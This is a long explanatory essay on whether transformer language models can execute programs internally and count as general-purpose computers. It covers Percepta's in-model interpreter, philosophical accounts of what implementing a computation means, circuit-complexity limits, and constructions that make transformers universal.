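# Transformers That Run Programs Internally: Whether They Become General-Purpose Computers, and What Follows for Capability, Verification and Oversight

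## The claim that a transformer could become a computer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. The standard design is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Language models write programs fluently but usually do not run them. When a task needs exact calculation, the model writes code, software outside the model runs it, and the result comes back as text. In *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, a post for the company Percepta, Tzamos (2026) described a small transformer that runs programs itself, and argued that a model able to do this would be a computer. If the argument holds, developers could have a new way to give models abilities, and people might be able to check more of what a model does.

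### How a transformer produces text

A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or chunks of digits (Videla, *Arithmetic Without Numbers*). The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The stack can have 12 to 96 layers or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. One run through this process is called a forward pass, and it yields a prediction for a single next token.

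What each layer does to a vector depends on the weights, the numbers in the network's matrices. Developers normally set the weights by training the network on a large amount of text. They measure the error in its predictions and adjust each weight slightly to reduce it, a procedure called gradient descent. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, whatever text the model is processing.

A layer has two main parts. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention carries information from one position to another, and most of the argument about transformers as computers depends on it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate attention with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". To be useful, the vector at "it" needs information from "chicken" and "road", several words earlier, because "it" could refer to either.

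Attention does this with three vectors per position, which the layer computes by multiplying the position's current vector by three weight matrices. The query represents what the current position needs from the text before it. The key is what other positions' queries match against, and the value is the content that a match passes on. For the current position i and each position j up to and including i, the layer computes a score:

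score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here q is the query, k is the key, the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share. With only two positions, scores of 2 and 0 give shares of about 88 and 12 percent, so the output is a blend of both values. Scores of 10 and 0 give the first position more than 99.99 percent, so attention behaves almost like fetching one stored item from a known place.

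Each layer runs several of these computations side by side. Each one is called a head and has its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with queries and keys of 64 numbers each.

A forward pass gives only one token, so software around the network generates longer text with a decoding loop. The software picks a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The loop never changes a token already written. Each position draws only on itself and the positions before it, so the keys and values of old tokens stay the same as the text grows, and the software can store them in a "KV cache" and reuse them.

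The cache saves a lot of recomputation, but each new query must still be compared with every stored key. The thousandth token takes a thousand comparisons per head, and the millionth takes a million. The total over a text of a million tokens is around half a trillion comparisons per head. People rarely ask a chatbot for a million tokens, but a computer program can easily take millions of steps, and a model that wrote down every step would need comparisons on this scale.

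### Sending 3 + 5 to another machine

The usual way around the problem is a tool call, a request by the model for outside software to do something and return the result. Tzamos illustrates it with the sum 3 + 5. The model writes a line of code, `python -c "print(3+5)"`. Generation pauses while software monitoring the model's output sends the line to a Python interpreter (a program that runs other programs) in a sealed-off environment. The interpreter returns 8, the software inserts it into the text, and generation resumes. Tool calls require no change to the weights, and *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) acknowledges that they are the straightforward option where software can pause the model and call Python.

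A second workaround uses a scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model that stores, edits or routes its text. The scaffold splits a long task into pieces, keeps the intermediate results, and calls the model repeatedly on short stretches of text.

In Percepta's system, the model adds 3 and 5 by writing a program of four instructions: put 3 on the stack (a pile of working numbers), put 5 on the stack, add, and output. Decoding continues without a pause, and the next tokens are the execution trace, a step-by-step record of the program running. The trace shows 3, then 5, then 8, then the output of 8 and a halt. The interpreter is in the transformer's own weights, so no other program interprets the instructions. *Loom* (2026), a later paper on a rival design, describes it as an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple low-level instruction language, inside a seven-layer transformer.

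### Where the argument comes from

The investment firm General Catalyst announced Percepta in October 2025 as an "AI transformation company". Percepta's business includes bringing AI tools into Maryland's state agencies. Its *Field Notes* (2026), the index of its research posts, dates "Can LLMs Be Computers?" to 11 March 2026 and credits it to Christos Tzamos "with others at Percepta". It is a company blog post that ends with a hiring notice, as a reader on the programmers' forum Hacker News pointed out when another reader called it a paper. By late March Percepta had also released transformer-vm, code that compiles programs into transformer weights.

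The idea of a transformer as a computer was already several years old when Percepta published its post. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) showed that a transformer with hand-chosen weights, placed in a loop, could emulate a computer with a simple instruction set. The input sequence held both the instructions and the memory. A month before Percepta's post, MIT's Poggio Lab argued from theory that an ordinary transformer layer is already such a machine, with keys and values as the stored program, attention as the read step and the feed-forward part as the processor.

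Others have counted the software outside the model as part of the computer. *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, a forum post from the GPT-4 era, described the model and its scaffold together as a new kind of general-purpose computer. Tzamos, by contrast, wants the computing to happen inside the model, and treats anything outside it as a way to make up for the model's weaknesses.

In March 2026 he wrote that language models could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but, without outside help, still made mistakes in basic addition and failed small Sudoku puzzles. Tools and scaffolds work around this weakness but don't fix it. He then asks whether a model can carry out computation internally, reliably, efficiently and over very long stretches. A model that could do so would stop being "merely a coordinator of computation" and become a computer itself.

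### The five premises

Tzamos does not lay the argument out in numbered steps. Set in order, it rests on these premises:

1. A model that delegates computation does not itself compute. Tzamos argues for this by analogy. Humans cannot fly, and building aeroplanes did not change that; it gave them a machine that flies for them. In the same way, a model that sends 3 + 5 to Python has specified a calculation, and something else has done it. The ability, as he puts it, "still lives outside the model".

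2. A transformer can run arbitrary programs internally, reliably and efficiently. Tzamos readily grants that theorists had already shown transformers able, in principle, to simulate any computer. His complaint is that such a proof says little about practice, because one simple operation on a real machine may turn into a long string of steps in the simulation. For his own system he reports that each instruction takes at most five tokens, that C programs run correctly for millions of steps, and that the trace comes out at more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. The speed depends on a special form of attention in which the cost of a lookup grows with the logarithm of the trace's length, so that doubling the trace adds only a fixed amount of work per step.

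3. Whatever does that is a general-purpose computer. This premise carries the argument from what the system does to what it is. Tzamos gives it no separate defence. He does describe the system as a "RAM computer", meaning a machine with memory it can read and write at any address, and he says that its restricted form of attention is enough for Turing completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory.

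4. Running programs internally gives a model something that tools do not. The post's boldest line on this is that "a system that cannot compute cannot truly internalize what computation is." A more technical reason concerns training, and it needs the explanation below.

5. Developers can then add abilities to a model's weights as they add modules to software. Software grows when people write new components and connect them to old ones, and Tzamos expects AI systems to grow in a similar way, each new ability compiled into the model and connected to what is there "without retraining the whole system". The weights would become a place to install software, and gradient descent would no longer be the only means of changing a model. Pushed far enough, he suggests, this leads to systems that extend or rewrite their own weights.

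Several readers quoted a passage that gives the technical reason for premise 4 in *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference* (2026), the Hacker News discussion that the user u1hcw9nx opened the day after publication. According to the passage, "the whole process remains differentiable" because the execution trace is part of the forward pass, and the executor becomes a "trainable computational substrate" that developers can build into a larger model. A process is differentiable if one can calculate how a small change in any of its numbers would change the result. Gradient descent needs this information, but an outside Python interpreter does not supply it, so the training signal stops at the code that the model wrote. If the signal could pass through the running program, training could adjust the rest of the model to the program, or even adjust the program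 itself.

A copy of the post saved on 22 March lacks this passage. Percepta may have withdrawn it, or the person who made the copy may have missed it. The passage had already shaped how people understood the argument. *The Internalization of Computation*, an essay published two weeks after the post, calls differentiability "the part that should stop you cold". Other readers were less impressed by premise 4, and within two days of the post's publication some were asking what the system offered over a language model that controls an ordinary computer.

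The first three premises are enough for the conclusion in the post's title, that a language model can be a computer. The other two concern why that matters. If Percepta's transformer is a computer but there is no reason to prefer it to an ordinary one, premise 4 fails and the conclusion is true but has no practical importance. Premise 5 also requires more than the March system showed. That system was a small transformer built to execute programs, whereas a developer who wants to add modules to a language model has to put them into weights that already do another job. Agrawal (2026), in *Qwenputer*, has since compiled a processor into the weights of Qwen 3.5 4B, a working language model, and *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists further additions to models of the same family, including a file system.

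### A guarantee, and a window

Tzamos makes two more claims, which are not part of the main argument but matter a good deal to anyone who would have to trust such a model.

To test the system on a long exact task, Percepta compiled a Sudoku solver and had the transformer execute it. It solved a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes, and Tzamos reports 100 percent accuracy on Sudoku benchmarks. He also claims a guarantee of correctness that is "universal rather than benchmark-specific," meaning that if the compiled solver is correct, the transformer will execute it correctly on every puzzle. The guarantee covers only the execution, so the programmer must still write a correct solver.

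The other claim is that in-model execution lets people see how an answer was computed. Tzamos calls tool use "opaque" because the model hands over control and gets back an answer from a black box. In-model execution is described as "transparent" because the trace records each step and the decoding loop never hands the work to anything else. For 3 + 5, the text of a tool call shows the line of Python and then the 8, while Percepta's trace also shows the 3 and the 5 going onto the stack and the addition that replaces them with 8.

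## What it means to run a program internally

Both ways of adding 3 and 5 put an 8 in the model's text. The first premise of Tzamos's argument is that a model that delegates computation does not itself compute, so the model has computed the 8 only if the addition ran inside it. Whether that is right depends on what counts as running a program and what counts as inside the model.

### Recall, describe, execute, delegate

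Suppose someone asks a language model for 47 × 86, which is 4,042. The model can do four different things with this computation.

A model asked to multiply 47 by 86 can recall the answer if training stored the product in its weights. It can describe the method by writing "multiply 47 by 6, multiply 47 by 80, and add the two results", without calculating any of those results. It can execute the method by calculating 282 and then 3,760, and adding them to get 4,042. Or it can delegate the calculation to Python by writing `print(47*86)`.

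Tzamos separates a model that describes algorithms, reasons about them or directs tools from a model that executes the steps. He leaves out recall, which is the easiest to mistake for execution, since either way the model produces 4,042 with no outside help. Telling them apart requires knowing how the model produced the answer. A definition of execution that only requires a system to pass through the same series of states as the program is far too easy to satisfy.

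### The rock that runs every program

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, runs every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and rules that determine which state comes next. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and answers it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

A rock's exact physical condition never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can therefore label its condition in the first minute s₁, in the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. We can then match these conditions to the states of a machine that alternates between A and B. If we count the rock as "in A" during s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇, and "in B" during s₂, s₄ and s₆, it goes through ABABABA over the seven minutes, just as the machine would. The same method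 works for any rock and any machine. The philosopher John Searle similarly argued that one could see his wall as running WordStar, a word processor. If this reasoning is right, running programs does not distinguish a transformer from a rock.

Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched the rock to only a single run of the machine. The machine is the whole table of rules, including rules for states that a given run never visits. To implement the table, a system must be set up to follow every rule. If a rule leads from A to B, the system must be such that it would go from A to B however it had reached A. The rock fails because a passing cloud at 12:03 could have put it into a physical state that Putnam's labels don't cover.

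Chalmers shows that this alone does not exclude systems that meet the definition without really running the program. A clock with a dial (any part that stays where one sets it) still counts as running every automaton that takes no input. An automaton that takes input is harder to imitate, because its next state has to depend on what arrives, but a system can do it by also keeping a record of all its inputs. Chalmers imagines one machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another that works out at length whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. If the first machine is given a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as running the prime test under the definition so far.

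A transformer language model keeps such a record in its cache, which holds keys and values for every token so far. So even correct output on every possible input can't establish that the model ran one particular program.

To fix this, Chalmers requires each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with the rules holding for every combination of values. A working computer has such parts in its memory cells, since one cell can be changed without changing the others. The zero-printer fails because no part of it holds the divisor currently being tried. Some false implementations still meet the requirement, but they would have to grow so fast that one with three parts would triple in size at every step. Chalmers treats them as more of a logical problem than a practical one.

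Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's claim: over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. We can grant this here, because people want a computer for inputs they haven't tried yet, and a match with one past trace doesn't help with those.

### Parts with a job to do

*Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini, 2007) starts from how engineers explain machines, which is by describing the parts, what each is for, and how they fit together. On Piccinini's account, a computing mechanism is one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings (and possibly its own internal states) by a general rule that covers all the relevant strings. It executes a program when one component, the program, causes another, the processor, to perform different sequences of operations.

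Defining computation by a system's function allows for mistakes. A machine that answers 4,052 to 47 × 86 has failed at multiplying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that, on a purely causal account, it has successfully computed some other function. Such an error by Percepta's transformer would clearly be a failure, since its makers calculated the weights so that it would run programs. The case is less clear for a model trained to predict text. When such a model slips in the middle of a long multiplication, I doubt there is always an answer to whether it has failed to execute the method or succeeded in producing the sort of thing people write when they multiply.

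Philosophers still disagree about what computing is. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir defends the view that a system computes only if its states mean something, though he notes that many philosophers have settled on the mechanistic account. The choice makes little difference for multiplication, since the numerals stand for numbers either way.

Chalmers and Piccinini together supply a workable test. A system executes a program if one can fix in advance which of its states stand for which of the program's states, and then find that:

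- each state brings about the next one by the program's rules;
- this holds for any input that fits in the system's memory, including inputs nobody has tried;
- if someone changes part of a state midway, the later states follow from the changed one.

"In advance" comes from another reply to Putnam, in which Jack Copeland objected that Putnam chose his labels only after he knew which states he needed. Percepta's trace can illustrate the last condition. If we replace the 3 with a 4 once the trace shows 3 and 5 on the stack, a system that is executing the program arrives at 9, but one that already had the 8 ready does not.

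The Poggio Lab claims that a transformer layer corresponds part for part to a computer's working cycle. This is a claim about the design, and by this test it doesn't establish that a given model executes long multiplication. To show that, one would still have to find the partial products 282 and 3,760 in the model and check that it uses them to produce 4,042.

### Four places for a running program

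People call a computation "internal" to a transformer in four situations, which differ in where the program's state is stored between steps and in how much the software around the network does.

In the strictest sense, a transformer runs a program internally when the whole computation takes place within one forward pass. The vectors passed from layer to layer hold the state, and the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can take. Multiplying two small numbers may fit within that limit, but searching for the solution to a hard Sudoku does not, because the number of steps required isn't known in advance.

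A looped transformer removes that limit by feeding its output vectors back in as input, so the same layers run as often as the program needs. In the design by Giannou and colleagues, the intermediate states are vectors, so a researcher who wants to show that they include 282 needs a way to read numbers off them. The requirement to fix the reading in advance matters in practice here, because the vectors also carry 47 and 86, and a sufficiently powerful decoder could do the multiplication itself and output 282 even if the vectors didn't contain it.

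Percepta's system runs its program in the decoding loop. The model writes each step as tokens and looks back at them later, so the state is in the text. The weights apply the program's rules, while ordinary software appends each token, stores the keys and values and, in this system, maintains the search structure that makes the lookups fast. Each token of the trace needs its own forward pass, and the software must select a token between passes, so the disputed passage about differentiability was wrong to place the trace in "the forward pass".

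Finally, a scaffold may delete, move or rewrite parts of the text between passes. The model then no longer works from everything it wrote, and the scaffold may be doing some of the program's bookkeeping.

Tzamos is referring to the decoding loop when he says that the model executes a program itself. He counts an outer loop that stores intermediate state as outside the model, but his own system also depends on such a loop to append tokens. His distinction is still defensible because appending a token and fetching it again involve none of the program's rules, so the weights must perform operations such as addition.

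### Difficult cases

A model that has memorised all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers can answer 47 × 86 correctly, but not 147 × 86. Piccinini counts lookup tables as borderline cases of computing, which people may have to settle by stipulation. Under the test above, the model is not executing long multiplication, because no state in it corresponds to 282, the intermediate result of 47 × 6. Yet long multiplication also uses a table, the single-digit one that children learn, so recall can be a legitimate step in a larger execution. In practice, the size of the table required helps to distinguish recall alone from execution. A table of all products of two ten-digit numbers would need about 81 quintillion entries, far more than any network could store, so a model that reliably gets such products right on random examples must be doing more than recalling them.

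A right answer can also follow a wrong trace. Suppose the model writes 292 and 3,760 and then gives 4,042. Those numbers add up to 4,052, so the answer did not come from the trace. The model may have recalled it, or worked it out within a forward pass without using the written steps. Suppose instead that it writes 272 and 3,770 and then 4,042. Here the errors cancel, so the model may have reached the answer by correctly adding two wrong numbers. The text alone doesn't show whether it did. Someone would have to change one of the written numbers, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes too.

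It is harder to judge whether a model runs a program internally when a scaffold trims the trace. Tzamos compares his trace to a notebook in which one can add lines but never alter them, whereas a trimming scaffold removes lines. If it simply removes the oldest ones, the program will eventually fail, because the current value of some variable may have been written a million tokens ago. If the scaffold works out which values are still current and keeps those, it is managing the program's memory, so the model and scaffold together execute the program. If the model marks the lines to delete and the scaffold only deletes them, the model's weights determine what is kept.

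A developer could compile an adder into the weights of a language model without any later layer reading its output. The adder would pass the test, because for any two numbers it receives, the right sum appears in its part of the vectors. But for Piccinini, whether something is an arithmetic unit depends on "what it contributes to its containing mechanism", and this adder contributes nothing. The model still can't add, even though it contains a working adder. A program in the weights gives the model an ability only if the rest of the network uses it.

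### Aeroplanes, implants and notebooks

That case is awkward for Tzamos's analogy between a model that uses tools and people who fly by aeroplane. The analogy is right about dependence, since people can't fly without the plane and a model without Python has to manage alone. It does less to show that the passenger is missing anything that matters, because someone who needs to be in Lisbon by the evening doesn't need to be able to fly unaided. In the Hacker News discussion that u1hcw9nx opened, one reader made the same point about software, asking what problem it solves to move the tool into the model when it was already part of the overall hybrid system.

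The best-known philosophical version of this reply is Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998), which compares three people judging whether a shape on a screen fits a socket. One rotates the shape in her mind, another presses a button that rotates it on the screen, and a third, in an imagined future, uses a brain implant to rotate it. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to count the implant, but not the button, as part of the person's thinking. They argue that a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts when it happens outside it. They give long multiplication with pen and paper as an everyday example, and ask what would change if people always carried a pocket calculator.

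On this view, whether an outside resource counts as part of the mind depends on how reliably it is available when the person needs it. "The Extended Mind" gives the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at its contents, and trusts what he finds, so the paper concludes that the notebook holds some of his beliefs. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about beliefs, which she finds more contentious, from the claim that some of a mind's processing can happen outside the head. Counting Python as part of the system requires only the claim about processing, but Otto's conditions are still a good guide. A chat product in which the model calls Python for every sum and uses whatever comes back meets them well. The same weights on a laptop with no tools do not, and neither does a model that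 often guesses when it could have called Python.

The argument both supports and weakens Percepta's case. If the implant counts as part of the person, an interpreter that the rest of a model uses counts as part of the model, even though engineers put it there. But then a dependable external tool counts too, so moving it inside makes no difference in principle. A sceptic can also argue in the opposite direction that if Python on another machine is not the model's own ability, neither is a copy of an interpreter in the weights. Parity alone gives no reason to prefer one conclusion over the other.

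The test for execution is more useful here because it doesn't require deciding where a mind ends. In a tool call, the states that follow one another by the program's rules are states of the Python process. So Python executes the program and the model does not, although the system containing both can multiply. Chalmers notes that a machine can run one program by running another, and Percepta's transformer is itself a program on an ordinary processor. If relying on another machine for the physical work disqualified a system from executing a program, it would disqualify the transformer too.

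Tzamos's further claim, that a system that cannot compute cannot truly internalise what computation is, is weaker. Taken literally, it applies to no language model, since every forward pass is a computation, and Piccinini's account of computation explicitly covers most neural networks. If "compute" means executing long programs exactly, the claim is that understanding computation requires this ability, and Tzamos offers no evidence for that. Programmers understand programs whose billions of steps they could never carry out by hand, and a pocket calculator executes its steps without understanding anything. A model may learn more about programs by running them, but an experiment would have to show that.

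The first premise holds in a narrower form. A model that sends a program to Python does not execute the program itself, and it needs the tool to have the program run. But the model does compute when it decides what to send, and the model and tool together, which is the system people use, can do the sum. Tzamos also overstates the contrast when he writes that today's models cannot execute the steps themselves. Elsewhere in the same post he says only that they do not do so reliably over long, exact computations. That claim is about how well models execute, so measurement can settle it.

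## What makes a machine a general-purpose computer

Under premise 3, a transformer that runs arbitrary programs internally, reliably and efficiently is a general-purpose computer. Tzamos describes his system as Turing complete and as a "RAM computer". The second description is stronger because it implies that the system needs about as many steps as an ordinary processor would. A machine can fit both descriptions and still run out of memory before it finishes anything useful. Universality in principle, efficient simulation, and practical use with finite memory are therefore separate requirements.

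### Tapes, addresses and stored programs

The usual standard for universality is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the next state, and the direction to move the head.

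A machine with a very small table can add 1 to a binary number. The head starts at the right-hand end. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and the machine stops. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1, leaving 1100 (twelve).

That machine can do nothing else. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine and its input from the tape, then carries out that machine's steps. Its table can be small too, and in 2009 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. The Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, holds that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. If so, a system that can imitate a universal machine can run any program. Some programs never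 stop, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so a universal machine must also be able to run forever.

A universal machine treats a program as data. Ordinary computers do the same and are called stored-program computers. They keep instructions in the same memory as the numbers the instructions work on, and a program counter holds the address of the next instruction. To make a computer do something new, a programmer writes different instructions into memory without changing the wiring.

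A Turing machine is slow because its head must move along the tape one cell at a time to reach the cell it needs. A random-access machine can compute exactly the same things, but it can read or write any numbered cell in one step. Theorists who study algorithms mostly use a version called the word RAM. Each of its cells holds a word, which is a number just long enough to serve as an address, and adding or comparing two words also takes one step. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference in speed with sorting. Sorting n items takes about n log n steps on a word RAM but at least about n²/log n on a Turing machine with one tape. For a million items, that is about 20 million steps against 50 billion, ignoring constant factors.

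### One forward pass is a shallow circuit

A single forward pass can't simulate a universal machine, because it always ends after the same number of layers. Theorists study how much a single pass can compute by comparing the transformer to a circuit.

A circuit passes bits through gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, with no loops in the wiring. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If all gates at the same level work simultaneously, depth corresponds to time. A circuit has a fixed number of input bits, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one per length.

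TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same as the input gets longer. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT, the circuits may use threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. In the "uniform" version of the class, one simple procedure must generate the circuits for every input length. Without this rule, the circuits could solve problems that no program can, because a designer could put a different answer into each of infinitely many circuits.

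Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that everything a transformer can do in one forward pass lies in uniform TC⁰. In outline, a shallow circuit can do each operation in a layer. Attention needs the threshold gates because it averages over all n positions, which requires adding n numbers at once. Stacking the layers multiplies the circuit's depth by the number of layers, which doesn't grow with the length of the input. The bound holds for any weights, so training can't change it.

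The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision, or about 20 bits for a million tokens, which is enough for a number to point to any position in the text. Real models use 16 or 32 bits however long the text is, so for long enough texts they are weaker than the model in the proof. Chiang (2024) later extended the bound to precision far beyond anything practical in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*. The bound fails with unlimited precision, but a single weight could then hold an infinite amount of information. Musat (2026) points out in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that networks with such weights are more powerful than Turing machines, which is a good reason not to use them as a model of anything one could build.

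TC⁰ probably excludes problems such as solving systems of linear equations exactly, deciding whether a path leads from one point to another along one-way links, and tracking the state of an arbitrary finite automaton. The proofs rest on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time, though few expect it. The limits also concern inputs that grow without end, so a real transformer may handle small cases of all these problems easily, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge.

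Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism, the property that made transformers successful. A transformer processes all positions of a text at once, which is why developers can train it on so much data, but any equally parallel design will probably be just as limited in how many steps it can perform in sequence. That limit matters when running a program, because step 500 usually can't begin until step 499 has produced its result.

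### What writing things down adds

The decoding loop removes the limit on depth because a whole forward pass produces each new token, and later passes can read it. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinković proved in 2021 that a transformer working this way can simulate any Turing machine. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey lists this theorem among those that assume arbitrary precision and no limit on the number of intermediate tokens.

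A transformer that only appends tokens has no tape to write on, so it must work out from the history what the tape would now contain. Suppose that each token records one step of the Turing machine: the symbol it wrote, its new state, and the way the head moved. The head starts at cell 0, writes 1 and moves right. At cell 1 it writes 0 and moves right, and at cell 2 it writes 1 and moves left. To continue, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head, which it finds in three operations:

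1. It adds up the head's movements, +1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1.
2. It looks for the most recent step at which the head was at cell 1, which is the second step.
3. It reads off what the machine wrote then, which is 0.

Attention can do all of this, but the first two operations don't fit together easily. Attention computes averages and not sums, so after i steps it gives the head's position divided by i. Cell 1 comes out as 1/3 after three steps and as 1 after one step, and the two no longer match. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solved this with a device they call the layer-norm hash. It replaces a number x with a vector of length 1 that points in the direction (x, 1, −x, −1). Dividing both x and 1 by i doesn't change the direction, so the unwanted division drops out. When two such vectors serve as query and key,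 their product is

φ(x) · φ(y) = (xy + 1) / √((x² + 1)(y² + 1))

which equals 1 if x = y and is smaller otherwise. For cells 3 and 4 it is about 0.997. For cells 1,000 and 1,001 it falls short of 1 by only half a trillionth, a difference that a standard 32-bit number near 1 can't record. This is why the proof lets the precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and it shows that the assumption matters in practice.

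The proof also assumes idealised attention only to the highest-scoring positions, whereas softmax always gives the others a little weight. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, Jiang and colleagues later needed only ordinary softmax and logarithmic precision, so universality doesn't depend on this idealisation.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each intermediate token simulates one step of the Turing machine, and they used this to work out which problems a transformer can solve with a given number of tokens. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight, because the transformer still can't solve any problem that needs more than a logarithmic amount of working memory. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly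 the problems in P, the class that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model that many times would probably be impractical.

### A one-instruction computer in thirteen layers

Theorems about Turing machines are little help to a programmer. Giannou and colleagues built something closer to a real processor, using SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction is enough for a universal computer. SUBLEQ(A, B, C) subtracts the number at address A from the number at address B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction C; otherwise it goes on to the next instruction.

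SUBLEQ can add 3 and 5 in two instructions. At the start, address a holds 3, address b holds 5 and a spare address z holds 0. The first instruction, SUBLEQ(a, z, next), subtracts 3 from 0 and stores −3 at z. Because the result is negative, the program jumps to next, the address of the second instruction. That instruction, SUBLEQ(z, b, next), subtracts −3 from 5 and stores 8 at b.

The looped transformer's input is divided into a scratchpad, a memory and a list of instructions. Every column carries its own address, written as a string of +1s and −1s. With 1,024 columns, an address has ten entries. Its dot product with itself is 10, and its dot product with any other address is at most 8, so a query that contains an address scores highest at the column with that address. Attention still gives the other columns some weight, but multiplying all the scores by a large enough constant makes the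 resulting error arbitrarily small.

Each pass through the loop executes one instruction. The first layers copy the instruction that the program counter points to into the scratchpad, then fetch the numbers at its addresses. Feed-forward parts do the subtraction. Another layer writes the result back to memory, and the last layers check its sign and set the program counter either to C or to the next instruction. This takes at most 13 layers, regardless of the program's length.

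This is a full stored-program machine, because the weights stay fixed and the user changes the program by changing the input. However, the vectors must be wide enough to hold an address, which limits how many columns of memory a given network can use. A larger memory requires slightly wider vectors.

### Gemini and 2,027 rules

All these results concern weights designed for a proof. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) asked whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that people already use, is universal without any change to its weights.

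Schuurmans and colleagues' proof uses a Lag system, an old and very simple type of machine that works on a string of symbols. At each step it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, appends the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. They translated the 15-state universal machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules, each of which looks at two symbols. They then wrote one system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) and checked that Gemini applied every rule correctly when it always chose its most probable output. Because the rules cover every situation that can arise, this finite check shows that the model can continue the simulation indefinitely. They concluded that the prompted model is a general-purpose computer.

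This computer's memory is outside the model. Ordinary software holds the string, which may be far longer than the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and passes the model two symbols at a time. Ordinary decoding instead places each new token directly after the text the model has just read. The model must also be able to sometimes append two symbols instead of one, because otherwise the string would never grow, and Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a system with a fixed-length string is not universal.

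By the test for execution in the previous section, Gemini still runs the program, because its weights apply the rules and the software only moves symbols. But a lookup table of the 2,027 rules would work just as well. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, which is only a table that picks the next symbol from the last three, can simulate any Turing machine with the same decoding. The universality comes from combining a small set of reliable rules with a loop and unlimited memory, and nothing else that Gemini's weights encode contributes to it.

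The simulation is also extremely slow. Each rule reads a symbol and its right-hand neighbour and rewrites only the left one, so information travels left around the ring. Moving the Turing machine's head one cell to the left takes 2n steps on a string of n symbols. Moving it one cell to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps, because the system must send markers around the ring repeatedly. With 1,000 symbols, a single move to the right takes nearly a billion calls to Gemini.

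### Textbook algorithms at close to their textbook cost

A billion model calls for one move is a fair example of what Tzamos complained about in the older proofs. Even Merrill and Sabharwal's efficient construction is slow because it simulates a Turing machine, which has to move along its tape to reach data. A word-RAM program that executes t instructions may need about t² steps on a Turing machine, and the transformer then has to write about t² tokens.

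In Li and colleagues' main construction, the transformer keeps a log of everything the program writes to memory, instead of a tape. Each entry has a marker, the address in binary and the new value in binary, with a separator before each number. For 20-bit words, an entry takes 43 tokens. To read an address, one attention step finds the latest entry with that address, and a second fetches the value, which is always a fixed distance further on. Every instruction has the same four stages: read the program counter, fetch the instruction's operands, compute the result, and write the new entries to the log.

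The number of tokens per instruction grows only in proportion to the word length, which is about the logarithm of the running time. With multiplication or division, it grows as the square of the word length, because this transformer can't do either in a single pass and has to spread them over many small steps. Ignoring constant factors, a program of a million instructions takes 20 million tokens without these operations or 400 million with them, compared with a trillion by way of the Turing machine. Little room for improvement remains, because a trace that writes out a 20-bit number in binary needs at least 20 tokens to do it.

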